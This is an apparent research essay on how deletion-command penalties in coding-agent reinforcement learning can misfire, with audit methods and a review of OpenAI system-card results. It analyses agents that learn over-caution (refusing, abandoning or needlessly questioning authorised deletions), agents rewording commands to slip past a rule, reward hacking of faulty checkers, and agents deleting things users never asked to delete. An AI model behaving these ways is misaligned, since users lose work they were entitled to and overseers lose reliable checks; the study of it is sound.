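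Before anyone labels a command, the auditors need a written definition of harm that covers awkward cases, such as the backup table that a user's request included only by implication. They also need a third label for commands they can't classify from the log. Beno allows "unknown" and Kim and colleagues allow "unclear". Without such a label, the auditors have to guess, and their guesses are counted in the precision figure.

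An auditor can estimate precision, the share of flagged commands that are truly destructive, from a sample of those commands. Precision is best calculated separately for each rule, since an average can hide a bad rule on `rm -rf` behind a good one on `DROP DATABASE`. Commands from the same task are often near copies of each other, and an agent that deletes the same build folder ten times provides little more evidence than one that deletes it once. To account for this, Beno resamples whole families of related cases when calculating his intervals, and an auditor can do the same with whole tasks.

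An audit should also sample unflagged commands, because flags can't show what the rule missed. The FrogNano audit has this gap, since its second stage judged only the rollouts that the rules had selected. A simple random sample wouldn't help much. In the example with 100,000 commands, only 5 of the 97,907 unflagged ones are harmful, so 1,000 random picks would probably contain none. But finding none would also be compatible with the rule having missed up to about 375 harmful commands and caught only a fifth of the total. It makes more sense to sample more heavily from unflagged commands after which files, commits or table rows disappeared, and to weight the results so that they still represent the whole log.

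The person or model that labels a command should see the user's request, the earlier steps, and the state of the files or database before and after the command runs, but not whether the rule flagged it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and the same command, but a script or program that the command runs did damage in only one of them. A language model that saw the whole conversation but not the command's effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. When given a report of the effects, it blocked 1.0%. A labeller without that information would probably make similar mistakes, and the audit would then count many false positives as correct flags.

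Two or more labellers should judge the same commands independently. Kim and colleagues used three language models, which agreed on 93% of judgments. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.746, where 1 is perfect agreement. People should still check some of the labels, because similar models can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues say about five of their judgments were borderline. If all five were wrong, precision would fall from 5.7% to 4.8%.

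**Report an interval.** Suppose the auditors label 200 flagged commands and find 9 harmful ones. The estimate is 4.5%, but another 200 could easily have contained 6 or 13. Liu and colleagues use Wilson intervals for their smaller samples, and these suit an audit because they still work when the count is close to zero. For an observed share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

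For 9 out of 200, the interval runs from 2.4% to 8.3%. That is wide, but even at the upper end, the great majority of this rule's penalties would be mistakes. The formula assumes that the commands are independent and the labels are correct, so the real uncertainty is larger.

**The audit should be repeated as the agent changes.** Training alters which commands an agent runs, even when the change in reward is unrelated to commands. In the third round of FrogNano's training, Kim and colleagues introduced a penalty on long outputs. Over that round, shell commands fell from 81.9% to 66.1% of the agent's tool calls, and total calls per rollout fell from 52.2 to 38.6. A false-positive rate measured at the start of the round might not have held at the end.

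Outside researchers could use public logs to audit a rule, but these logs also change. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 real coding sessions from two sources, including the users' requests and the agents' commands. One source is the dataset that *SWE-chat* (2026) describes. Claude Code accounted for 85% of that dataset's sessions in the April 2026 release and 68.8% in the September release, so an audit of the April release would mostly measure the behavior of one product. The sessions also involve live users, so their base rate may differ from the one in training.

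As a penalty makes harmful commands rarer, the rule's precision falls. Suppose training cuts the harmful commands in the example from 100 to 10, while the agent deletes build folders as often as before. The rule still catches 95% of harmful commands and flags 2% of harmless ones, but its precision drops from 4.5% to about 0.5%, so almost all the remaining penalties fall on routine cleanup.

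## What a wrong penalty teaches an agent

When most of the commands a rule flags are routine cleanup, an agent in training has a reason to stop cleaning up. Whether it stops, and how many tasks it then fails, depends mainly on how well it can complete tasks without the flagged command. No published experiment appears to measure this for a deletion rule. A first answer can be worked out from the reward formula, and researchers have measured the effects of under-rewarding correct work for other reasons.

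### When avoiding the command pays

Suppose that a successful rollout earns 1 and a failed one earns 0. An agent that runs a certain command, such as `rm -rf build/` before recompiling, succeeds with probability $p$. If it avoids the command, it succeeds with probability $q$. The command does no harm, but the rule flags it with probability $f$, and a flag costs $L$ points (the penalty written as $\lambda$ in the earlier formula). On average, using the command earns $p - fL$ and avoiding it earns $q$, so the agent gains by avoiding it when

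$$L \cdot f > p - q$$

The right-hand side is the command's contribution to solving the task, and the left-hand side is its average price.

In this inequality, $f$ is the share of this command's harmless uses that the rule flags. If the rule flags every harmless `rm -rf`, $f$ is 1, no matter how low the rule's false-positive rate is over all commands.

Take $p = 0.8$, $q = 0.6$ and $f = 1$. The threshold is then 0.2.

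| Penalty $L$ | Average reward with the command | Average reward without it | Better-paid choice | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Using it | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Using it | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Avoiding it | 60% |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | Avoiding it | 60% |

A penalty of 0.1 has no lasting effect here, while a penalty of 0.5 lowers the share of solved tasks from 80% to 60%. Raising the penalty to 1 does not reduce success further, because the agent has already stopped running the command. With $L = 0.5$, the average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.6 as the agent stops running the command, so a developer who watched only the total reward would mistake this change for an improvement.

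Sometimes the command is essential. For example, the user may have asked the agent to remove a folder, so $q$ is 0. With $p = 0.8$, a penalty of 0.5 still leaves an average reward of 0.3 for trying. Once $L$ exceeds 0.8, the average reward for trying is negative, and giving up is better. The threshold is lower for harder tasks. If the agent succeeds only 30% of the time, a penalty of 0.5 already makes giving up the better choice. A single penalty applied to every task would therefore teach the agent to give up on the hard ones first.

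Repeated flags add up too. An agent that clears the build folder five times in one rollout receives five penalties, so even with $L = 0.05$ the total is 0.25, above the threshold of 0.2. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a similar problem with penalties for extra tool calls. A flat penalty is too harsh on complex tasks, where some exploration is legitimate, so the recipe allows some extra calls, such as six for a task that needs four. A similar allowance for deletions would spare some routine cleanup, but it would also leave one disastrous deletion unpenalized.

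The inequality also leaves out whether the agent checked before deleting. An agent that first lists the folder's contents and checks its Git status receives the same penalty $L$ as one that deletes blindly, so the penalty gives it no reason to check.

### Four attempts at the same task

The agent has no access to $p$ or $q$. In GRPO, a penalty's effect depends on what happened in a handful of attempts. Suppose that two of four attempts succeed with a cleanup command, one succeeds without it, and one fails without it. The table shows each attempt's reward, with its advantage over the group's average in brackets.

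| Attempt | No penalty | $L = 0.5$ | $L = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with cleanup | 1 (+0.25) | 0.5 (0) | 0 (−0.25) |
| Succeeds with cleanup | 1 (+0.25) | 0.5 (0) | 0 (−0.25) |
| Succeeds without cleanup | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.50) | 1 (+0.75) |
| Fails without cleanup | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.25) |

With a penalty of 1, the two successful cleanups get the same score as the failure, and training makes all three less likely. The penalty also weakens the push against failing, from −0.75 to −0.25.

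The cleanups break even at $L = 0.5$, which agrees with the inequality. In this group, every attempt with cleanup succeeded and half of those without it did, so the observed $p - q$ is 0.5. But four attempts are too few to estimate $p$ and $q$ well. On an easy task, all four may succeed, and then the cleanup appears not to help and any penalty counts against it.

If all four attempts run the command once, each loses $L$ and the average also falls by $L$, so the advantages don't change. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) makes the general point that centring and rescaling a group's rewards can remove any adjustment that treats them all alike. On tasks where every attempt triggers a deletion rule equally, the rule can therefore produce thousands of flags and teach the agent nothing.

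That changes when the agent gives up on one attempt. Suppose the deletion is essential and the agent makes four attempts. It runs the deletion in three of them, succeeding in two and failing in one, and gives up in the fourth without running it. With $L = 1$, the rewards are 0, 0, −1 and 0, and the average is −0.25. Giving up then has an advantage of +0.25, the same as each success. Without the penalty, its advantage would have been −0.5.

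Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that in groups of two, total rewards of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all give advantages of about −0.71 and +0.71. By the same arithmetic, if both attempts succeed and the rule flags one of them, a penalty of 0.01 discourages the flagged attempt about as strongly as a penalty of 1. A tiny penalty therefore doesn't protect against false positives on tasks that the agent always solves. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, so a smaller penalty has a smaller effect in them.

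Liu, Dong and their colleagues propose standardising each kind of reward separately and then adding the results. With equal weights, this method gives the two successful cleanups in the table −0.37 each, the success without cleanup +1.37 and the failure −0.63, before a final rescaling across the whole batch. The cleanups now score higher than the failure, but training still discourages them.

The same work also reports that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often maximises the easy one regardless of how the two are weighted. This is a concern for deletion penalties because avoiding a command is much easier than repairing a bug. One remedy tested there is to give the easier reward only when the model has met the harder goal. For a deletion rule, that could mean giving a bonus only to rollouts that trigger no flags and also pass the tests, so an agent that gives up gets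 no reward. The drawback is that a destructive command in a failed rollout would then go unpenalised.

### Penalising the whole rollout or one step

In the group with $L = 1$, the advantage of −0.25 penalizes the correct fix as well as the cleanup. *TAPO* (2026), which studies agents that search for information, calls this kind of error credit misassignment. In its example, two rollouts make identical tool calls but reach different final answers, and GRPO gives every step of the failing rollout the same negative advantage.

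*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows algebraically that the tool calls an agent makes right after an error get negative credit if the final answer is wrong, even when those calls fixed the error. Deleting `node_modules` and reinstalling the packages is one such repair. Under a rollout-level penalty, it could lose credit twice, once because a rule flagged the deletion and once because the agent failed elsewhere in the task.

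For KAT-Coder-V2.5, the developers chose a different method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. A step's advantage then depends on how much better or worse things turned out than the critic predicted. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* gives three reasons for the choice:

- Harnesses often split one session into several training samples, for example after compressing the conversation. These samples share an outcome but start from different points, so it's hard to say which attempts belong in one group.
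- The critic can use information that the agent doesn't have, such as the final test results, which makes its predictions more accurate. The developers discard it after training.
- PPO can assign credit turn by turn, so a penalty for one bad tool call need not affect the whole rollout equally.

When a deletion rule wrongly penalizes a cleanup command, PPO's usual formula lowers the advantage of that step by the full penalty, and the advantages of earlier steps by smaller amounts the further back they are. It doesn't change the advantages of later steps, so a correct fix that the agent writes after the cleanup would keep its credit.

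The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a compromise, MT-GRPO, which trains early turns on a mixture of their own feedback and the final outcome.

A step penalty targets the flagged command more precisely, but it can't correct a wrong flag. If the trainer keeps the outcome advantage of +0.25 for a successful cleanup and subtracts 1 from the command's own tokens, the fix keeps its +0.25 while the command gets −0.75. This discourages the command three times as strongly as the rollout penalty does. Unlike the rollout penalty, the step penalty also doesn't cancel out when all four attempts run the command, unless the trainer also subtracts an average penalty.

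Moving the penalty doesn't raise the threshold either, since the rollout's total reward is the same. It can lower the threshold, because many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards, and the penalty arrives immediately while success arrives at the end. With a discount of 1% per step and 50 steps left, a success is worth only about 0.61 when the agent decides whether to run the command. The threshold in the first example drops from 0.2 to about 0.12. For the essential command it drops from 0.8 to about 0.48, so a penalty of 0.5 would be enough to make giving up the better choice.

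A trainer could instead base a step's credit on how much the step changed the chance of success. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent that had already found the fees it needed on a web page. The agent then searched for a phrase copied from the question, misread the lack of matches and answered 0. That search received a credit of −3.48. The same search might have received a different credit in another rollout, whereas a pattern rule gives a command the same penalty every time.

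### What the agent does instead

Training makes the agent use the flagged command less often and do whatever the better-scoring attempts did instead. Some of these replacements are improvements, and others are overly cautious.

| Replacement | When it pays better than the flagged command | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower deletion, such as removing only the stale file | When it solves the task about as often | Often a safer result, since less can go wrong |
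| No deletion, with the old files left in place | When the tests still pass | Clutter, and perhaps a confusing failure in a later build |
| A question to the user | When the training setup answers questions or rewards them | A delay, which is needless if the user has already authorised the deletion |
| A refusal, or a task abandoned halfway | When $L \cdot f$ exceeds $p$ | No result |

The agent may also learn to reword the same action so that the rule misses it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that models learn to avoid whatever a faulty checker rejects.

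Leftover files are the easiest effect of a wrong penalty to overlook. If a coding task's reward comes only from tests, an agent that leaves its temporary folders behind scores as well as one that deletes them, and scores higher if a rule wrongly penalizes the deletion. KAT-Coder-V2.5's rule in favour of cleanup would counteract this.

Rewards for caution lower the thresholds further. If a refusal earns $a$ instead of 0, it has a higher expected reward than running the command once $L \cdot f$ exceeds $p - a$. If a needless question earned the 0.10 that Tu and Tu give for a correct escalation, and ended the rollout, the threshold for an essential command with $p = 0.8$ would fall from 0.8 to 0.7. *Synthesize and Reward* gives a full point for making no tool call on examples where that is the right response. Such rewards are useful if the agent can recognise those examples, but mistakes in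 recognising them add to the effect of a false positive.

What an agent learns to do instead also depends on what it already tries. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in its model of GRPO, training can't create a kind of answer whose probability starts at zero. An agent that never asks questions in training won't learn to ask them from this penalty, but training can reinforce refusal in an agent that already refuses now and then.

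The habit of avoiding cleanup might also spread between tasks, because the same model handles all of them. The agent can skip optional cleanup without losing reward, and it could carry that habit into a task where the user has asked for a deletion. This is a conjecture about training, and whether released models behave this way would need to be tested directly.

### Measured harm from wrongly low rewards

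Research on faulty rewards uses "false positive" differently. There, a positive result means the reward checker accepted the solution, so a false positive is a wrong solution that earns a reward, and a false negative is a correct solution that earns none. A deletion rule's false positive lowers the reward for correct work, so it corresponds to a false negative in that research. The terms "wrong rejection" and "wrong acceptance" avoid this confusion.

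The best measurements for coding agents come from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which checked SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks taken from real software projects. In each task, the agent reads a bug report and writes a fix, and hidden tests decide the reward. Two language models judged whether each test required something that neither the bug report nor the code mentioned. Wherever they suspected this, they wrote a different reasonable fix and ran the tests to see whether it failed.

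Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes. A task that looks too hard for the agent often just has such a test. In a training set drawn from the original tasks, 74% of the tasks that the starting model never solved had one, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

The two kinds of faulty task had very different effects on training, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. Faulty tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of the groups but only 0.9% of those with differing rewards. Faulty tasks that it sometimes solved made up 16.6% of the tasks and 19.5% of the groups with differing rewards. As in the four-attempt examples, a penalty changes the agent only when it applies to some attempts and not others, because a penalty on every attempt cancels out.

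In one task, the bug report calls for a deprecation warning without specifying its wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence the original developers wrote. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and earned the reward, and four others failed only because of this test. Training therefore favoured knowing the sentence over fixing the problem. In another task, 30 of 40 attempts did what the bug report required but earned no reward, and the only attempt that earned one did more than was required.

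Zhang and colleagues then trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty, with three runs for each set. Training on the audited set gave higher scores on unseen tasks than training on the original set, by 2.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Pro, the model trained on the original tasks did no better than the untrained model (53.5% against 53.8%). Dropping only the never-solved tasks didn't produce a similar gain, perhaps because those tasks hardly affected the training.

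These differences are modest, and individual runs from the two sets overlapped on each benchmark. The audited set also had more hard tasks that the model could learn from, and Zhang and colleagues can't separate the effect of those tasks from the effect of removing misleading rewards. Still, the study is good evidence that wrongly low rewards do lasting damage in the kind of training that would include a deletion penalty.

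It's harder to say from this how much damage a deletion rule does. Each bad test in SWE-Gym has its own quirk, such as requiring one particular sentence, so an agent probably doesn't learn much of a general habit from them. A deletion rule makes the same mistake in every task that involves cleanup. On the other hand, the agent can often finish the task without the deletion command, but it can't guess an unstated requirement.

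*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a different kind of wrong reward. Some environment variables in the sandbox overrode system settings, so the programs that checked the agent's work read the wrong values. This corrupted the results for about 6% to 7% of samples, in effect flipping their rewards. Sandbox timeouts invalidated a similar share of rollouts. In an audit of early rollouts, about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the agent.

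A single fault could leave the agent with empty output for about 40 steps of a rollout. The team at first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. After they repaired the environment, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

That is a large effect from a fairly small share of bad rewards, but it is weaker evidence than the SWE-Gym comparison because the team fixed several faults together and reports no controlled test of any one of them. The flipped rewards also include failures counted as successes, while a deletion penalty directly causes only the opposite error, so the tenfold change can't be used to estimate the penalty's effect.

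### What the theory of noisy rewards covers

Some theoretical results are reassuring about wrong rewards, but only under conditions that a pattern rule breaks. Rad and colleagues consider a checker that gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0. It accepts a correct solution with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR. The difference is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

In their model, if $J$ is positive, the share of wrong solutions shrinks towards zero, as it would with a perfect checker, but more slowly. With $J = 0.5$, training needs roughly twice as many steps. If $J$ is 0, there is no systematic progress, and if it is negative, the trained model gets worse. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, with artificial errors in the rewards, training switched from improving the model to making it worse at $J = 0$, as predicted.

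The simple form of this result depends on several assumptions:

- The reward is either 0 or 1.
- The chance of an error depends only on whether the solution is correct, and on nothing else about it.
- The model sometimes produces a correct solution to begin with.
- Training takes small steps, and the calculation follows the average over many samples.

A deletion rule violates the second assumption because its errors depend entirely on whether the solution contains a certain piece of text. Penalties that add up within a rollout also violate the first assumption.

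For example, suppose the training program gives every flagged rollout a reward of 0 and every other rollout the correct reward. The flagged command is essential in 5% of tasks and never used in the rest. $J$ is then 0 in the tasks that need the command, so the agent gets no useful signal from them, however long training lasts. In the other tasks, $J$ is 1 and the agent learns normally. Averaged over equal numbers of correct solutions from every task, TPR is 0.95 and FPR is 0, so $J$ is 0.95 and the theory seems to predict almost normal learning, even though 5% of tasks provide no useful signal.

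A trainer who knows the error rates can try to correct the rewards. Cai and colleagues do this with a formula that recovers the true reward on average. If $\rho_0$ is the rate of wrong acceptances and $\rho_1$ the rate of wrong rejections, the corrected reward is

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

where $\tilde R$ is the reward that the checker gave. The formula requires $\rho_0 + \rho_1$ to be below 1 and both rates to be the same for every solution. Cai and colleagues say plainly that errors which depend on content violate this. They report that their corrections still worked in tests with some less regular errors. For a deletion rule, though, $\rho_1$ is 1 for correct solutions that use the command and 0 for the rest. A correction based on the average rate gives every flagged solution the same new score, so a successful cleanup still looks like a failure.

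Egashira and colleagues studied errors that depend on content, which makes their experiments more relevant. They trained two models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract long decimal numbers, and deliberately added faults to the checker that graded the answers. One faulty checker gave no reward for correct answers that used a common formula markup. The models first stopped using that markup, then learned the arithmetic, and finally scored close to what they reached with a perfect checker.

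A more extreme checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Training again recovered, though after a longer delay, and the smaller model learned to answer in Chinese.

In these experiments, $p$ and $q$ from the earlier inequality are roughly equal. The model can solve a sum just as well with different markup or in another language it knows, so it loses time but little accuracy. A false positive on `rm -rf` should be about as harmless wherever a narrower deletion works equally well. Where nothing else works, a better comparison is a checker that rejects every answer from one subject, a case Egashira and colleagues mention but don't test in detail. With such a checker, training on that subject stalls at best.

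An agent could do worse than stall if the penalty is large enough to make giving up score higher than trying. Giving up then acts like a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and Egashira and colleagues found that wrong acceptances could do far more damage than wrong rejections. When their checker rewarded any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text with invented results, and accuracy collapsed. When the trigger was "Certainly", they mostly kept solving the sums correctly and levelled off at a lower score. The most damaging triggers were those that the model already used often and that tended to accompany wrong answers. By this reasoning, an agent that often abandons tasks before training begins would be the most at risk from a large penalty.

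Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and also concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. They still consider wrong rejections harmful. In a maths experiment by Xu that they cite, a model scored 51.82 when trained with a rule-based checker's wrong rejections and 54.46 when a second model corrected them. Random errors can also do lasting harm when training has a fixed length, because training may end before the agent catches up.

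Most of this evidence comes from short maths problems, where a model can change its wording without changing the result. In the review, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found no training studies on checking agents' work. Zhang and colleagues' SWE-Gym comparison appeared two months later, and it examines faulty hidden tests rather than penalties on commands.

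## Evidence on whether trained agents become over-cautious

An agent is over-cautious if it refuses, abandons, leaves unfinished or needlessly asks about a safe action that the user has authorised. In theory, a large enough penalty on deletion commands makes an agent behave this way, but the evidence on whether real agents do is patchy.

OpenAI has the longest record, having trained its coding models to avoid destroying users' work since at least November 2025. Its published scores show no clear sign of over-caution, but most of them reward an agent for leaving things alone, so they are poorly suited to detecting it. The best-documented failures of its GPT-5.6 models, from July 2026, involved too little caution, with agents deleting things that nobody had asked them to delete.

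### How to measure over-caution

The test tasks must involve deletions that are both authorised and safe. In Kaya and colleagues' simulated shop, for instance, the user asks the agent to remove a staging table that is no longer in use. An agent that leaves the table in place fails the task without preventing any harm.

| Behaviour | What to count | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Runs in which the agent declines before trying | Instructions that forbid deletion |
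| Abandoned task | Runs that the agent starts but ends without the requested result | Lack of skill, a limit on steps, or a harness that blocks the command |
| Needless question | Runs in which the agent asks for permission it already has | Instructions to ask before every deletion |
| Leftover files | Runs in which the agent's own temporary files remain after it declares the task finished | Forgetting, or keeping the files for debugging |

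A raw count of abandoned tasks overstates over-caution because agents also abandon tasks for other reasons. A weak agent, for example, abandons many tasks because it can't do them. To allow for this, a tester can give the agent similar tasks that need no deletion and see whether it abandons those as often.

To count leftover files, a checker has to compare the files before and after the run and work out which ones the agent created.

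Needless questions are harder to define, because some questions are worth asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, defines a question as unnecessary if the agent could already act on the request and no policy or ambiguity required it to wait for an answer. OpenAI treats such questions as a way of avoiding the task.

OpenAI applies this definition in a monitoring test, where a second model reads the agent's reasoning and tries to tell whether the agent asked needlessly. The test measures how easy the behaviour is to detect, not how often it happens. In a companion test on destructive actions, detection improved sharply with GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family, because Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly. OpenAI points out that this doesn't necessarily mean Sol deleted more.

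OpenAI also scores how its models handle confirmations when they operate a computer on a user's behalf. On general confirmations, GPT-5.5 scored 0.94 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.93. OpenAI doesn't explain the scoring, but the scores presumably measure whether a model asks when its instructions require it to. If so, an agent that asked before every click would score very well, and the scores are weak evidence of how often the models ask needlessly.

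### Why an avoidance score can't show it

OpenAI's main measure is an avoidance score, which reflects how well an agent avoids destructive actions and preserves the user's changes. An agent that took no actions would get a perfect score.

The effect of partial inaction is easy to calculate if the score is the share of runs without damage. Let $a$ be the share of tasks that the agent attempts, $v$ the share of those attempts that do no damage, and $c$ the share of undamaged attempts that complete the task. Then

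$$\text{avoidance} = 1 - a(1 - v), \qquad \text{avoidance and completion} = a \cdot v \cdot c$$

Suppose that $v$ is 80% and $c$ is 60%.

| Tasks attempted | Avoidance | Avoidance and completion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 48% |
| 50% | 90% | 24% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

An agent that gives up on half its tasks raises its avoidance score from 80% to 90% without becoming any more careful in the tasks it attempts. Its combined score halves, which shows the loss but not the cause, because a less capable agent would also have a lower combined score.

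### OpenAI's reward for leaving a user's edits alone

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models for coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. Suppose the user edits a file while an agent is working on it to fix a login bug. The agent finds a change it didn't make, takes it for an error and restores the old version, which erases the user's edit.

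OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a reward aimed at this problem. During reinforcement learning, a second model simulates the user and makes conflicting edits while the agent works. The agent gets a reward if it doesn't revert them.

Unlike a pattern rule, this reward depends on what happens to the simulated user's edits, whichever command the agent runs. The agent loses no points for an authorised `rm -rf build/` if the user has no edits in that folder. OpenAI's models are therefore indirect evidence about pattern rules, and one would expect them to be less over-cautious than an agent that loses points for every `rm -rf`.

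One weakness of the reward is that an agent can also earn it by never reverting anything, including its own mistakes. OpenAI doesn't say how large this reward was compared with the reward for completing the task, so outsiders can't tell whether inaction ever earned more than acting.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75 on avoidance, against 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI designed the evaluation to check that the training worked, and the scores did improve. But these are three different models, so the training may account for only part of the gain.

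OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line program so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. These instructions could lead the model to ask extra questions, which wouldn't lower an avoidance score.

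OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models and adds two new scores:

| Model | Avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The two new scores come from deliberately difficult tests with long rollouts, in which the agent has to undo its own changes in a workspace that also contains the user's changes. These tests are much closer to a test of over-caution, because an agent that leaves everything alone fails to undo its work. GPT-5.3-Codex could score 0.88 in one column and 0.08 in another because avoiding damage during an ordinary task is a different skill from separating the agent's edits from the user's at the end of a long task.

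### Did GPT-5.3-Codex become too cautious?

GPT-5.3-Codex looks like a clear case of over-caution. OpenAI rewarded it for not reverting a user's edits. Its avoidance score was 12 points higher than its predecessor's, but its perfect reversions fell almost to zero. Perhaps it had learned not to revert anything, even its own work.

The last column is evidence against this. An agent that reverted nothing should leave the user's work intact nearly every time, but GPT-5.3-Codex preserved it in only 8% of runs, down from 18%. The model may have undone changes wholesale, for example by restoring every file to the last commit, which removes both the agent's edits and the user's. Or it may have lost track of which edits were its own. OpenAI doesn't describe the errors or define "user work preserved" exactly. If a run had to meet some further condition to count, a passive agent could score low and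 this argument would be weaker.

The simulated-user training is also a poor explanation for the difference between the two models, because both had it. The added instructions are a more plausible cause of the rise in avoidance from 0.76 to 0.88. OpenAI later disclosed that it had evaluated and deployed earlier models with extra prompting to stop them overwriting users' work. Some of the rise may therefore come from a few sentences of instructions, and might disappear if a developer left them out. The models also differ in other ways, including general coding ability.

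GPT-5.4 Thinking is a more likely case of over-caution. OpenAI describes the goal as reverting the agent's own work while respecting the user's changes, so a perfect reversion presumably requires the user's work to survive. If so, subtracting the percentage of runs with perfect reversions from the percentage with the user's work preserved gives the share in which the agent protected the user's work but didn't cleanly undo its own. That share is 9% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 35% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 5% for GPT-5.5.

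An over-cautious agent would produce this kind of run, but so would a careless one that edited twelve files and forgot two of them. Someone would have to read the transcripts to tell whether the agent chose to leave its changes in place or overlooked them.

### Training GPT-5.5 to clean up after itself

OpenAI argues that a good agent should distinguish its own work from the user's, protect the user's changes by default and recover from its mistakes. For GPT-5.5, it therefore changed its training to teach agents to revert their own changes after long rollouts while protecting a simulated user's work.

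Perfect reversions nearly tripled, from 0.18 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.52, and the other two scores rose by four points each. More cleanup did not lead to more damage, so cleaning up and protecting the user are not always in conflict.

This is the most encouraging result in the series for anyone who wants a careful agent that still tidies up. It fits the idea that an agent learns to do both when training rewards both, whereas a penalty on deletion commands encourages only caution. However, the evidence is weaker than the size of the gain suggests. The test closely resembles the training, so GPT-5.5 may have improved less at clearing build folders or resetting test databases. OpenAI also doesn't compare GPT-5.5 with a copy that lacked this training. The model still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of runs, although the test was deliberately hard.

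### GPT-5.6 and the combined score

OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting users' work without needing the extra cautious prompting, while also making them more autonomous. OpenAI's wording suggests that the prompting had reduced autonomy to some degree, but it does not say by how much.

OpenAI also changed its evaluation and now reports a combined score, the share of runs in which the model completes a challenging task correctly and overwrites nothing it should have kept. The testers deliberately place the user's changes where the agent is likely to overwrite them. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

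| Model | Avoidance only | Avoidance and correctness | Correct share of the undamaged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

Terra and Luna, which are smaller and cheaper models, overwrite more and complete less. This looks like a lack of skill and certainly not excessive caution.

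Sol is five points worse than GPT-5.5 on avoidance, but the two are equal on the combined score. Avoidance alone would make Sol look like a clear step backwards, even though it delivered as many correct and undamaged results. Sol may have attempted a few more tasks that GPT-5.5 would have left unfinished, or it may just be a slightly better programmer. Knowing whether OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 with the cautious prompting in this comparison would help in choosing between these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't say.

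The difference may also be noise. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks. If there were 100, the 95% intervals would run from about 80% to 93% for GPT-5.5 and from 74% to 89% for Sol.

More importantly, half of GPT-5.5's undamaged runs didn't produce a correct result, and the scores can't tell us why. Two very different agents would get the same 0.88 and 0.44:

- One attempts every task, does no damage in 88% of them and completes half of those correctly. It isn't over-cautious at all.
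- The other gives up on 40% of tasks. It does no damage in 80% of those it attempts and completes about 92% of the undamaged ones. It is a strong programmer with a serious caution problem.

GPT-5.5 is probably much closer to the agent that attempts everything. This is a guess based on the difficulty of the tasks, which OpenAI describes as challenging and which a model can easily get wrong. Counting the runs in which each model stopped early or asked a question would show whether it is right.

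### GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users asked for

OpenAI found that Sol showed too little restraint. It more often than GPT-5.5 took actions that went beyond what the user intended.

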